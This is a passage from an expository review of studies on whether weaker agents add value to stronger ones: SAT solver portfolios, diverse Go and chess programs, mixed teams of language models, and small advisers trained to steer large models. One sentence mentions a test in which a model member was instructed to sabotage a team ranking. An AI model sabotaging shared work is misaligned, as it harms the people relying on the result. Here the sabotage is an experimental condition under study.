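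The contests also had two advantages that a team of helpers may lack. Firms specified in advance what a solution had to achieve, so they had a good way to select one. They could also draw on many people. An average problem attracted about 240 readers and ten submissions, and only about one submission in 22 won a prize. The results show that a large crowd of experts can fill gaps in a strong team's knowledge, but not that a given weak agent is likely to do so.

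### How wide the gaps were

None of these studies had a gap close to 95 versus 20. In the experiment with 79 groups, the best member averaged 51 points and the average member about 41. On the room assignments, groups and individuals achieved at least 80% of the maximum score in more than 85% of cases. Bahrami and colleagues produced their widest gaps only by making it harder for one person to see, and that person could still follow the discussion as well as the other. The contests have no common scale of ability, but most of the outsiders were trained scientists.

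The gap in skill would be much wider between a person and a superhuman system. Under the confidence-sharing model, if the system were right 99.9% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the person would have to be right about 90% of the time to improve the result. Someone who was right 60% of the time would lower the pair's accuracy to 99.1%, making errors nine times as common. These figures extrapolate well beyond the model's data, and people might defer more readily to a machine with a famous record than to a friend.

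Demonstrability may also fail when the gap in skill is this large. Members of a group can accept a proof from their best member only if they can follow it, which in the letters-to-numbers puzzle requires only adding up ten digits. A person who can't follow the system's reasoning has to trust its answer or check it some other way.

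## Tests with solver programs and game-playing programs

Researchers can measure exactly what a weak program adds to a group by running the group with and without it. The most precise figures come from SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be made true.

### Why solvers fail on different problems

SAT solvers use two main methods. A *local search* solver sets each variable to true or false, then keeps changing the settings until the formula is true. It can find solutions very quickly but can never prove that none exists. A *complete* solver systematically rules out whole groups of settings, so it can find a solution or prove that none exists, though it may take far too long.

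Xu and colleagues report that in the 2011 SAT competition's category of randomly generated formulas, the local search solver Sparrow solved 362, all of them satisfiable. The complete solver MPhaseSAT_M solved 359, including 104 that it proved unsatisfiable. But every complete solver failed on nearly a third of the satisfiable formulas.

A solver fails here when it runs out of time, which the competition limited to 5,000 seconds per formula. A complete solver with unlimited time and memory would eventually settle any of the formulas, so a second solver adds answers that the first could reach eventually but not within the limit.

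Checking a solution takes almost no time, because a program only has to put the values into the formula. A group can therefore run several solvers and accept the first solution that passes, and a weak solver's mistake can't replace a strong solver's right answer. Few of the groups in earlier sections could check answers this easily.

### Choosing a solver within the time limit

Running many solvers at once uses many times the computing power of running one. Xu and colleagues avoided this with SATzilla, the newer of their two selectors mentioned earlier, which had the same 5,000-second limit as each solver alone. SATzilla may first run one or two solvers briefly. If they don't solve the formula, it measures features of the formula, such as the number of variables, and uses them to predict which solver in each pair would do better. It then runs the solver that wins the most comparisons for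 the remaining time.

| Type of formula | Best single solver | SATzilla | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3% | 80.8% | 82.0% |
| Crafted to be hard | 49.7% | 66.0% | 73.7% |
| From practical applications | 71.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

SATzilla beat the equal-budget baseline in all three categories, by about 20 percentage points on random formulas. The gain was smallest on practical problems, where most solvers had similar designs and tended to be slow on the same formulas. SATzilla depended on records of how every solver had done on similar formulas, and a group facing a new kind of problem would lack those records.

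### Modest solvers with large contributions

Xu and colleagues measured a solver's marginal contribution by rebuilding SATzilla without it and comparing the results. The table shows four examples, as percentages of the formulas that at least one solver could solve.

| Solver | Type of formula | Solved alone | SATzilla's loss without it | Perfect selector's loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clasp2 | Crafted | 67.4% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
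| Sol | Crafted | 52.5% | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Glucose2 | Applications | 85.0% | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| MPhaseSAT64 | Applications | 79.4% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Sol came only 11th of 24 in the competition, but removing it hurt SATzilla's performance more than removing any other solver. Clasp2's figure is low partly because the portfolio also contained the very similar Clasp1. Removing both lowered performance by 6.3 points, still less than removing Sol did.

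SATzilla usually lost more than a perfect selector would have. Without Sol, other solvers could still handle some of its formulas, but SATzilla did not always pick them. An extra solver can also lead the selector to make worse choices. For example, removing Minisat from the applications portfolio raised SATzilla's result by 0.4 points.

A solver's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the solvers could join. Suppose the group is scored by coverage, the number of formulas that at least one member can solve. If *k* solvers can solve a formula, only the first of them to join adds it to the group's total. Each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/*k* of the credit. A solver's Shapley value is the sum of its shares over all the formulas it can solve.

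Fréchette and colleagues calculated Shapley values for four SAT competitions, with a small bonus for speed. In the 2013 applications track, a solver called minipure solved 156 formulas, while the winner solved 231. Minipure ranked third from last by number solved but second by Shapley value. On average, it got about a ninth of the credit for each formula it solved. Another solver, Nigma.NoPB, solved 166 formulas but got only about a twenty-fifth of the credit for each, because many other solvers could solve the same ones.

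Even so, minipure solved just one formula that no other entrant could. Its high Shapley value shows it would have helped many possible groups, but it added very little to the full set of 28.

Some entrants in these competitions were far weaker than the winner. In the 2013 random track, gNovelty.GCwa solved 48 formulas, while the winner, itself a portfolio of solvers, solved 179. gNovelty.GCwa was the only entrant to solve three of the 48, so adding it to the winner would have raised the winner's total by at least three formulas, or 1.7%. In the 2014 applications track, sattime2014r solved 29 formulas and the winner solved 231, but other entrants could solve all 29. A very weak solver can therefore add something to a strong one, but one cannot tell from its low score whether it will.

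*A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) applies a similar analysis to constraint solvers, which handle tasks such as scheduling, and shows a larger gain. The best single solver, OR-Tools, scored 49.8%. The best pair, OR-Tools and Yuck, scored 62.0%, although Yuck ranked low in the 2021 competition.

### Go programs that vote

A move in Go can't be checked instantly, because its value depends on the rest of the game. Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe (2013), in *Multi-agent Team Formation*, therefore had programs vote on each move. Their team of four consisted of Fuego, the strongest program, with Pachi, MoGo and GnuGo. A team of six added two weakened versions of Fuego. Each team played 1,000 games against Fuego on a small board. Teams of four or six copies of Fuego did the same, as an equal-budget baseline.

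To measure ability, Marcolino and colleagues gave Fuego 50 times its usual thinking time and treated its choice as the best move. At normal speed, Fuego chose that move in 52.3% of positions, Pachi and MoGo in about 41%, and GnuGo in 26.4%. If the programs' errors were independent, four copies of Fuego would choose it 79.6% of the time and the diverse team only 57.5%.

In actual games, the diverse team often did better than the copies. The 2013 paper reports that the diverse team's win rate against Fuego was 17% higher than that of Fuego alone and 7% higher than that of the copies. An extended version, *A Detailed Analysis of a Multi-agent Diverse Team*, by Marcolino, Zhang and colleagues, reports gains of 18.7% and 11%. But when the teams played White, the lead over the copies was statistically significant only with a database of opening moves, and when they played Black, only without one.

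The calculation was wrong because copies of Fuego tend to make the same mistakes. Marcolino and colleagues prove that a diverse team can beat copies of its best member only if, in at least one position, another program is more likely than that member to choose the best move or less likely to choose a particular bad one. This seems to happen fairly often in Go. Even GnuGo was significantly more likely than Fuego to find the best move in 12 of 100 positions.

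But a program that finds the best move can still be outvoted. In one game that the extended study analyses, GnuGo chose a strong 11th move in all 100 repeated trials, while Fuego chose it in only two. Most of the other programs preferred a worse move, so the diverse team would have played GnuGo's move only 15% of the time. At move 63, several programs besides GnuGo favoured a move that killed a group of Black's stones. The diverse team would have played it 88% of the time, compared with 63% for the copies of Fuego.

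A single weak program can rarely change the result of a vote like this. The experiment also didn't compare teams with and without GnuGo, so it doesn't show whether the weakest member improved the team's results.

### Diverse versions of AlphaZero

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested diversity among much stronger players. They trained a team of ten versions of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They rewarded nine for reaching different kinds of positions from their teammates, and trained the tenth, player 0, only to win. Together, the ten versions played the same number of training games as an ordinary AlphaZero.

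The team then played against the ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions. A lead of 50 points on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, corresponds to an expected score of about 57%.

| Who played for the team | Score against AlphaZero | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.25% | 30 |
| A player chosen for each opening from its record | 57.18% | 50 |
| The best player for each opening, chosen in hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

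Most of the improvement, 30 of the 50 points, came from Player 0 being a better single player, perhaps because it had trained against more varied opponents. The other 20 points came from choosing a player for each opening, since Player 0 was the strongest overall but not the best in any one opening. Zahavy and colleagues made these choices using the results of hundreds of other games from the same opening against the same opponent. A team in a new situation would have no such record.

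On chess puzzles, every player searched for a solution, and a rule chose among the solutions by comparing how favourably the players rated their positions. With the largest search budget, the team solved 9.2% more puzzles than player 0 alone on a set of 200 known to be hard for computers. On four other sets, the gain was under 2%, and on one of these the team did slightly worse than player 0. On one set, the rule gave no gain, though a perfect selector would have solved 11.1% more puzzles.

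Zahavy and colleagues also compared the diverse team with repeated searches by player 0. On a set of puzzles from the website Lichess, the team solved more at every search budget and team size they tried. This is good evidence that diversity can help more than extra attempts by the best player. But all the players were superhuman and fairly close in strength, so the result provides little evidence about what a weak player could add.

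### A human-like player joined to a stronger one

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) came closer to testing a weak helper. The study was inspired by the freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008, in which people played chess with help from programs. Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves, played the human's part at about 1900 Elo, the level of a strong club player. Its partner was Leela, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero.

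When the two recommended the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a *manager* chose between their moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried three kinds of manager:

- An expert manager, a strong version of the chess program Stockfish, judged the two moves itself.
- A trained manager saw the position but not the recommended moves. It had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in which positions.
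- A nearly ideal manager played out both options to the end of the game, using an exact model of how the opponent would reply, and picked the one with the better result.

Shoresh and Loewenstein first paired Maia with a version of Leela that was slightly weaker than Maia. Each player or team played 1,000 games against a limited version of Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

| Player or team | Average score |
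|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with the expert manager, at its best | 0.50 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with the nearly ideal manager | 0.80 |

All three managers produced synergy. The strongest expert manager would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself, but as a manager it did worse than one that never saw the moves. A likely reason is that it judged each move as if it, rather than Maia and Leela, would play the rest of the game.

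Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. They matched each version with an opponent of about equal strength, a newer Stockfish that looked 4, 7 or 10 moves deep, instead of giving the versions ratings.

At the smallest of the three gaps, the expert and trained managers both did better than Leela alone. The trained manager's gain was barely statistically significant, which over 1,000 games means it was at most about 0.05. The expert manager gained somewhat more. At the two wider gaps, neither manager improved on Leela. The nearly ideal manager gained considerably at every gap, although it used Maia's moves sparingly.

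Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a much weaker partner can contribute a few very valuable moves, but that these moves are hard to recognise. The trained manager's choices support the second point. No single feature of a position, such as the number of pieces left, explained those choices well, and a simpler manager that used only a weighted sum of such features ended up choosing the same partner every time. A person might therefore find it hard to learn a rule for when to overrule a stronger program.

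The first point is less certain, because the nearly ideal manager knew exactly how its opponent would reply. Suppose Leela is going to lose a game in which Maia disagrees with it 40 times, and each of Maia's moves has an independent 2% chance of turning the loss into a win. There is a 55% chance that at least one of those moves would win the game, and this manager would probably find it. Moves from a second Leela, or even random moves, might provide similar chances. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test these alternatives, so it is unclear how much of the potential gain depends on Maia's human-like play.

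Both programs also chose their moves without searching ahead. Leela normally examines many continuations before it moves, which would probably prevent some of the mistakes that Maia's moves correct here.

### Blind spots in superhuman programs

People who would lose almost every normal game to a superhuman program can still beat it in positions that it evaluates incorrectly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. People can easily beat this program, but it found a serious weakness in KataGo.

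One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help. The expert gets the program to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring loosely. The program doesn't detect the threat until it can no longer save the stones. The expert beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, even when the programs examined 100,000 positions per move, a level at which top professionals normally can't beat them. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it once after giving it a nine-stone head start.

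These wins show that a far stronger player can have a serious blind spot that a weaker one can recognise. This lends a little support, at least for some positions, to the Hong-Page assumption that someone can improve on the best agent's solution wherever it gets stuck. But the expert won by steering the games towards positions that the program handled badly, which is different from improving the program's play. As a teammate, the expert could warn the program about a ring in danger, but such warnings would rarely matter against opponents who didn't know the trick. In most other positions, the expert's suggestions would be worse than the program's own moves.

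The expert also had help finding the weakness, which another program had discovered by training against KataGo. A person working alone might never have found it.

Some blind spots disappear once the strong solver can practise on them. Zahavy and colleagues tested a less extensively trained AlphaZero on 53 chess positions that people can understand but computers often misjudge, including some based on a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. It solved 3.6% of them. After it practised by playing games from these positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96.2%. When it practised on a random selection of the positions, it solved 88.2% of the rest. But when it practised only on variations of one Penrose position and was tested on another, it solved 11.8%. A weak agent that points out a strong solver's mistakes could therefore be very useful for training it, but would have less to add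 once the solver had learned from them.

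## Experiments with mixed teams of language models

Unlike SAT solvers and Go programs, language models can read each other's answers and argue about them. A strong model can therefore try to persuade weaker ones, and they can point out its mistakes. Most experiments so far used models from 2024 and 2025, and in several, one model was much better than its partners.

### Four models, four rounds and a vote

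Pappu and colleagues tested teams on five sets of questions, including the one from Humanity's Last Exam described earlier. Four models first answered each question separately. They then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order, with no assigned roles or leader. Finally, each model answered again, and the most common answer became the team's.

| Questions (100 per set) | Best model alone | Other three alone | Vote without discussion | Team | Coverage |
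|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 80, 73.5, 69 | 83% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76, 61.5, 53.5 | 73% | 76% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 35, 33.5, 32.5 | 44% | 51% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 15, 14, 12.5 | 14% | 28% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 59.5, 37.5, 33.5 | 61% | 63% | 79% |

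No team beat its best member, so there was no synergy. The paper again reports shortfalls relative to coverage, here 6.3% to 41.1%. Compared with the best model alone, the teams fell short by only 0.6% to 14.3%. Each set had 100 questions, so a gap of a point or two could easily be chance, and only the loss on MATH-500 looks substantial.

Discussion did help the teams use their strongest model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a vote without discussion scored 14%, half of what GPT-5 scored alone, because the three weaker models could outvote it. After discussion, the team scored 28%, so the other models must often have adopted GPT-5's answers. On MATH-500, discussion raised the score by only two points.

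Pappu and colleagues also tried a more formal debate and a version in which models could give no response if they had nothing to add. A few of these teams beat the best model, but again by no more than two points. For example, the debating team scored 80% on GPQA Diamond, while the best model scored 78%.

All of these comparisons are with a single answer from the best model, whereas a team produced at least 24 responses per question: four first answers, 16 turns of discussion and four final answers. The experiment had no equal-budget baseline, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 could have done with 24 attempts.

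Coverage may also be too generous a target. GPQA questions have four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. On each question that the best model missed, there is a 58% chance that at least one of three random guessers would pick the right answer. Adding them to the best model would raise coverage from 78% to about 91%, slightly more than adding the three real models did.

### Naming the expert

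In another version of the experiment, Pappu and colleagues told each team which member had the most expertise on the question. The teams then beat their best member on four of the five sets, scoring 36% on Humanity's Last Exam and 60% on SimpleQA. But no real team gets such a hint, because the researchers used the answer key to name a member that had answered correctly whenever there was one. A team that always copied the named member would have scored 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam.

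The paper concludes that teams are better at identifying their expert than at deferring to it. The results on the question sets give mixed support for this. Telling teams which member was the expert raised their scores by 12 points on MATH-500, 9 on SimpleQA and 7 on GPQA Diamond, leaving them 4, 2.3 and 5.8 points below coverage. Teams therefore lost more points on these three sets by not knowing whom to trust than by failing to defer, while the reverse was true on the other two.

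The stronger evidence comes from ranking tasks with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. Only one member received an expert's reasoning about the items. The table gives the average error, where error is the total number of places by which the items were out of position.

| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Team of four experts |
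|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the first two tasks. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so the harm came from mixing an expert with non-experts, not from discussion itself.

Transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because they compromised instead of deferring to it. In one discussion, the expert explained why it wouldn't move a heating unit up the list, but another model still proposed a compromise position. On the Moon and student president tasks, teams that compromised more did worse relative to their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the size of the shortfall), and teams that deferred more did better. Results on the third task were similar but weren't significant. The shortfall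 also grew as teams went from two members to eight.

An automated search for better instructions reduced the team's error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, mainly by telling the other members to copy the expert exactly. The expert alone still did better, at 13.6. One advantage of compromise was that a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

Ranking tasks may exaggerate the problem because, unlike multiple-choice questions, they nearly always allow an answer halfway between two proposals. The expert's advantage also consisted of facts that only it had received, so the results are better evidence about the use of private information than about differences in general ability.

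### Picking one answer or blending several

If weaker members outvote the best one, a team can instead use a judge, which reads all the answers and picks one without changing it. The result can't be better than the best candidate. A team can also use blending, where a model reads all the answers and writes a new one. Blending can combine the good parts of several answers, but it can also spoil a right answer by mixing in wrong ones.

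Maryanskyy and colleagues compared these methods on 42 tasks, ranging from debugging and probability puzzles to poetry and rules for allocating organs. A panel of three other language models compared the answer from each three-member team with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means that the panel rated the two equally. Because the panel had also picked the answer for the teams that used a judge, the researchers repeated the comparison with two independent judges.

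| Team | Method | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judging | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judging | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus three times | Judging | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vote by members | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blending | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The most surprising result is in the first two rows, where replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku, a much weaker model, raised the win rate from 0.810 to 0.929. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer may make the best one easier to recognise by contrast. If so, Haiku could help even if its own answers were never chosen.

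They had not planned this comparison in advance and label it exploratory. The swap also changed the mix of model families, because Opus and Haiku are both Anthropic models. There was no team of just Opus and Gemini, so the improvement may have come from removing GPT-5.4 rather than from adding Haiku. If the judges sometimes preferred GPT-5.4's answer to a better one, removing it without adding another model might also have helped. The size of the effect also depended on the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the win rate rose from 0.756 to 0.893, but with DeepSeek it rose only from 0.595 to 0.631.

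The team of three Opus copies is an equal-budget baseline, at least in number of attempts. Both mixed teams with a judge beat it, and the one with Haiku cost half as much. But the independent judges declared a tie in all 756 comparisons involving the Opus copies. These judges included a third whose results the researchers set aside because it called almost everything a tie. Either the copies wrote nearly identical answers or the judges couldn't tell better answers from worse ones. If the judges couldn't tell, the baseline understates how much Opus gains from extra attempts.

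Claude Sonnet wrote the blended answers, and the panel compared them with answers from Opus, Anthropic's larger model. Some of the poor result for blending may therefore reflect Sonnet's limits as a writer rather than blending itself.

### Six answers from the best model

Blending had done much better in earlier work. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranged models in layers, and each model read all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. Using only openly available models, this system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of GPT-4o's 57.5%. In this test, a version of GPT-4 compares a system's answers to ordinary requests against reference answers.

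Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains came from mixing different models in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They used the same six models and the same blender, but also tried drawing all six answers from the strongest of the six, WizardLM.

| Source of the answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Average of the six models, each answering alone | 37.3% |
| WizardLM answering once | 53.1% |
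| One answer from each of the six models, blended | 59.1% |
| Six answers from WizardLM, blended | 65.7% |

The mixed team showed synergy, scoring six points above its best member, but it scored 6.6 points below the equal-budget baseline. The benefit came from blending several answers, and replacing five of WizardLM's answers with weaker models' answers reduced it. Wang and colleagues had run a similar test with a different result. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test's use of a weaker model for the repeated answers.

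Mixing models did little better when they had different specialities. Li and colleagues combined a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model in 13 proportions. On each of three tests, six answers from the relevant specialist beat every mixture. On questions about what a piece of code does, the best mixture scored 47.0%, while the coding model scored 49.5% with one answer.

Two mixtures did win when the three tests were combined and the team couldn't tell which test a question came from. They scored 60.0% and 59.9%, compared with 59.7% for six answers from the coding model, the best of the three on average. The advantage was tiny even though this setup should favour a mixed team, since each member is the best at something.

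Another test measured how a new member's ability affects its value to the team. The researchers blended 30 answers from one model, then added answers from a second. A second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about two points, while a model about five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Across more than 70 mixtures, results improved with both the average quality of the members and the diversity of their answers, but a typical difference in quality had 1.4 to 3.2 times the effect of a typical difference in diversity.

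The blender's ability also matters, because a weak blender can waste the strong solver's extra attempts. On competition mathematics, the specialist scored 69.6% with a single answer, but the score fell to 68.4% when the weaker general model blended six of the specialist's answers.

### A search with a test along the way

A weak member's mistakes do less damage if the team can test each answer before building on it. Teams can do this on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that were very hard for the models of 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A model can write the rule as a program and test it on those pairs.

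*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search for such programs. At each step, the method asks the model either to write a new program or to improve an earlier one. It uses the results so far to estimate a distribution of likely scores for each option, draws a random score from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. Promising options therefore get most of the attempts, but uncertain ones are still tried sometimes.

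Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes an extension that also chooses which model to ask. The company tested it on 120 puzzles, allowing up to 250 model calls per puzzle.

| Method | Puzzles with at least one correct program |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, new programs only | 23% |
| o4-mini with the search | 27.5% |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with the search | Over 30% |

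The better search accounts for more than half of the improvement from 23% to 30%. The rest, from 27.5% to 30%, is a difference of three puzzles out of 120. Even with equal budgets, the three-model team's advantage therefore depends on the method the baseline uses. It appears more than twice as large against plain repeated attempts as against o4-mini using the same search.

The models differed fairly widely in ability, at least in relative terms. On a different set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported scores of 6.1% for o4-mini, 3.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3% for DeepSeek R1. It listed costs per puzzle of about $0.86 for o4-mini, $0.81 for Gemini and $0.08 for R1. The mixed team therefore probably cost no more than o4-mini alone would have with the same number of calls.

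In one example from Sakana AI, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program for a puzzle that no model had solved alone, and R1 used it as a starting point for a correct one. R1 did what the Hong-Page theorem requires of a weak agent, which is to improve a solution where a stronger agent is stuck. The search used the example grids to test progress.

However, these are coverage figures. A program that fits the examples may still produce the wrong final grid, and the official test allows only two answers. With a simple rule for choosing those two, the three-model team solved 19.2% of the puzzles. Sakana AI doesn't report a two-answer score for o4-mini alone, so it is unclear how much of the weaker models' contribution would remain under the two-answer limit.

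### When one agent already does well

Gains from teamwork may also shrink as the best single model improves. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, in which members worked separately, reported to a coordinator, talked as equals, or combined the last two. The tasks, such as browsing the web or repairing software, required many steps, and each team had the same computing budget as the single agent.

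Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's cases, adding agents tended to make results worse. A strong agent has little room to improve, which would explain small gains but not losses. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the overhead of coordination. A team has to divide a fixed budget among its members and use some of it on messages, which leave out part of what each member has learned.

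By the paper's measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator that checked the work amplified them 4.4 times. On the planning tasks mentioned earlier, every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent, but teams whose members talked as equals did 9.2% better at web browsing.

The 45% figure is only a rough guide. The statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing. The limit doesn't apply to every kind of group, since SATzilla gained about 20 points over a solver that already solved 60% of its formulas. The study also varied the structure of teams and the general ability of models, rather than adding weak models to a strong one. The limit is still a bad sign for a solver that is right 95% of the time,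 because any budget it spent on consulting helpers would leave less for its own work.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

The scores from Pappu and colleagues allow a simple check of how often the four models miss the same questions. If the models' errors were independent, the share of questions that all four missed would be the product of their individual error rates.

| Questions | Missed by all four if errors were independent | Actually missed by all four |
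|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.2% | 8.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| SimpleQA | 14.0% | 37.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45.4% | 52.5% |
| MATH-500 | 4.5% | 21.0% |

The models failed on the same questions far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, even though most of the teams combined models from two companies. Some questions are harder than others for every model, and a mistake in the answer key would make all the models appear to fail together.

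Models from the same family seem to be more alike. Maryanskyy and colleagues analysed 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. People declared a tie in 34.9% of comparisons within a family and 28.8% of those between families. In a smaller set of human judgments, ties were more common between models of similar ability (31.9%) than between models of different ability (20.9%). But a tie shows only that two answers seemed about equally good, which is more likely when the models are equally able, and not that the models made the same mistake.

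Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, measured shared errors more directly. They tested 11 openly available models on multiple-choice questions and calculated a statistic called Yule's *Q* for each pair. Let *a* be the number of questions that both models get right, *d* the number that both get wrong, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one or the other gets right. Then

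*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*).

For the earlier pair with scores of 95 and 20, *Q* is 0 if their errors are independent, because 19 × 4 equals 76 × 1. It is 1 if the weak agent solves only problems that the strong one also solves, and −1 if it solves all five problems that the strong one misses.

To see whether stronger models make more similar errors, Teng and colleagues drew a map that placed similar models close together. Accurate models such as Qwen3 and Gemma-2 clustered near the centre, while somewhat less accurate ones such as GLM-4 lay further out. The researchers conclude that the strongest models are often the most similar and probably share blind spots. But part of this pattern is automatic, because the map also used the probabilities that models gave to each option, and two models that usually favour the right answer will have similar probabilities. The map covered only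 11 models of similar size, so it is limited evidence about stronger models in general.

The researchers then used these measures to choose teams of three, giving most weight to accuracy and a little to differences between members. The chosen teams averaged 75.5% on seven sets of questions, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen on accuracy alone. On four of the seven sets, both methods chose the same team. On the other three, replacing an accurate but redundant member raised the score by an average of 1.9 points. On six other sets, the average gain was 0.3 points.

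A majority vote over three answers from the best single model averaged 71.9% on the original seven sets, so the chosen teams beat an equal-budget baseline by 3.6 points. That baseline was probably weak, because the test asked for a single letter with no written reasoning, and asking a model for that letter three times adds little to its first answer. Letting the model reason before answering might have been a better use of the budget.

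All 11 candidate models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so they differed fairly little in ability. The method replaces one accurate model with another that is nearly as accurate but fails on different questions. The experiment did not test whether a much weaker model would ever be worth including in such a team.

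## Experiments with weaker advisers, judges and teachers

A weak agent can also help by advising the strong solver, judging its work or teaching it, without offering its own answer. This can improve the solver's search for a right answer. The agent can also tell the solver what someone wants, which the solver may have no other way to find out.

### Training a small model to give advice

Companies often sell access to their best models without letting customers retrain them. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model to write advice for a larger, unchanged one. The small model writes several alternative pieces of advice on a problem, the larger model answers once with each, and a scoring rule grades the answers. Training then makes the small model more likely to write the kind of advice that led to good answers. On the tax task below, the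 larger model made a first attempt, the adviser commented on it, and the larger model then revised it.

To save money, the researchers trained each adviser alongside a cheap model and then attached it to a stronger one.

| Task | Cheap model alone | Cheap model with adviser | Stronger model alone | Stronger model with the same adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations (share correct) | 64.8% | 76.8% | 67.2% | 85.6% |
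| Translation from Kalamang, a rare language (similarity to a reference translation) | 33.1 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repairs (average steps, fewer is better) | 19.1 | 14.4 | 31.7 | 26.3 |

In the tax experiment, a small model raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 18 percentage points, which is a large case of synergy. But the test had only 25 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than five of them. A second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain, because the cheap model also got to revise its answer with an untrained adviser, and its accuracy fell to 52.0%.

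On software repairs, the adviser saved the strong solver time without changing how many faults it fixed. The adviser learned to recommend searching the files for a relevant term instead of listing their contents. The saving was 17% for the stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. The 24.6% in the paper's abstract is for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers also tried letting the strong model decide when to ask for advice. It rarely asked.

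### Reasoning or information?

The adviser had practised on each task and received scores, while the strong model had not. The adviser may therefore have helped because of what it learned from practice, not because of any skill in reasoning. The translation results fit this explanation. After practising on 200 translations, the adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points, but raised GPT-5's by only 1.6, as GPT-5 already translated Kalamang much better. On competition mathematics, where GPT-4o mini was already well trained, an adviser made no significant difference.

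The tax task is harder to interpret because the strong model already had the complete filing instructions. The adviser may have learned which mistakes to look for, in which case it contributed both information and checking.

If the gain comes from practice, a trained adviser should be compared with a strong solver that has had the same practice. Asawa and colleagues did this on the translation task with two smaller models. The larger of the two scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with the smaller one as its trained adviser, and 42.4 when they trained it directly. An adviser is therefore mainly useful when nobody can retrain the strong solver.

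In another set of tasks, each imaginary user wanted reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, but the request did not mention it. A review of exactly the right length scored 1, and one twice as long scored 0.5. With 100 users, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.62 alone and 0.85 with a trained adviser.

These gains came from direction about what each user wanted, not from help in searching for a solution. GPT-4o mini could already write a ten-word review, but it lacked the information about which users wanted one. Giving it a list of all 100 users' preferences raised its score only to 0.63, so the adviser also helped by picking out the one preference that mattered. A simple program that looked up each user's preference by name might have done this as well.

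### A small model that organises a larger one's work

Advice can also be a program. In *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a small model wrote *workflows*, programs that call a stronger model one or more times and combine the results. After each attempt, the small model received the workflow's accuracy on practice problems and some of the mistakes, then wrote a new version. During training, a workflow received a reward of 1 if it beat all earlier versions, 0.5 if it beat only the previous one, and 0 otherwise.

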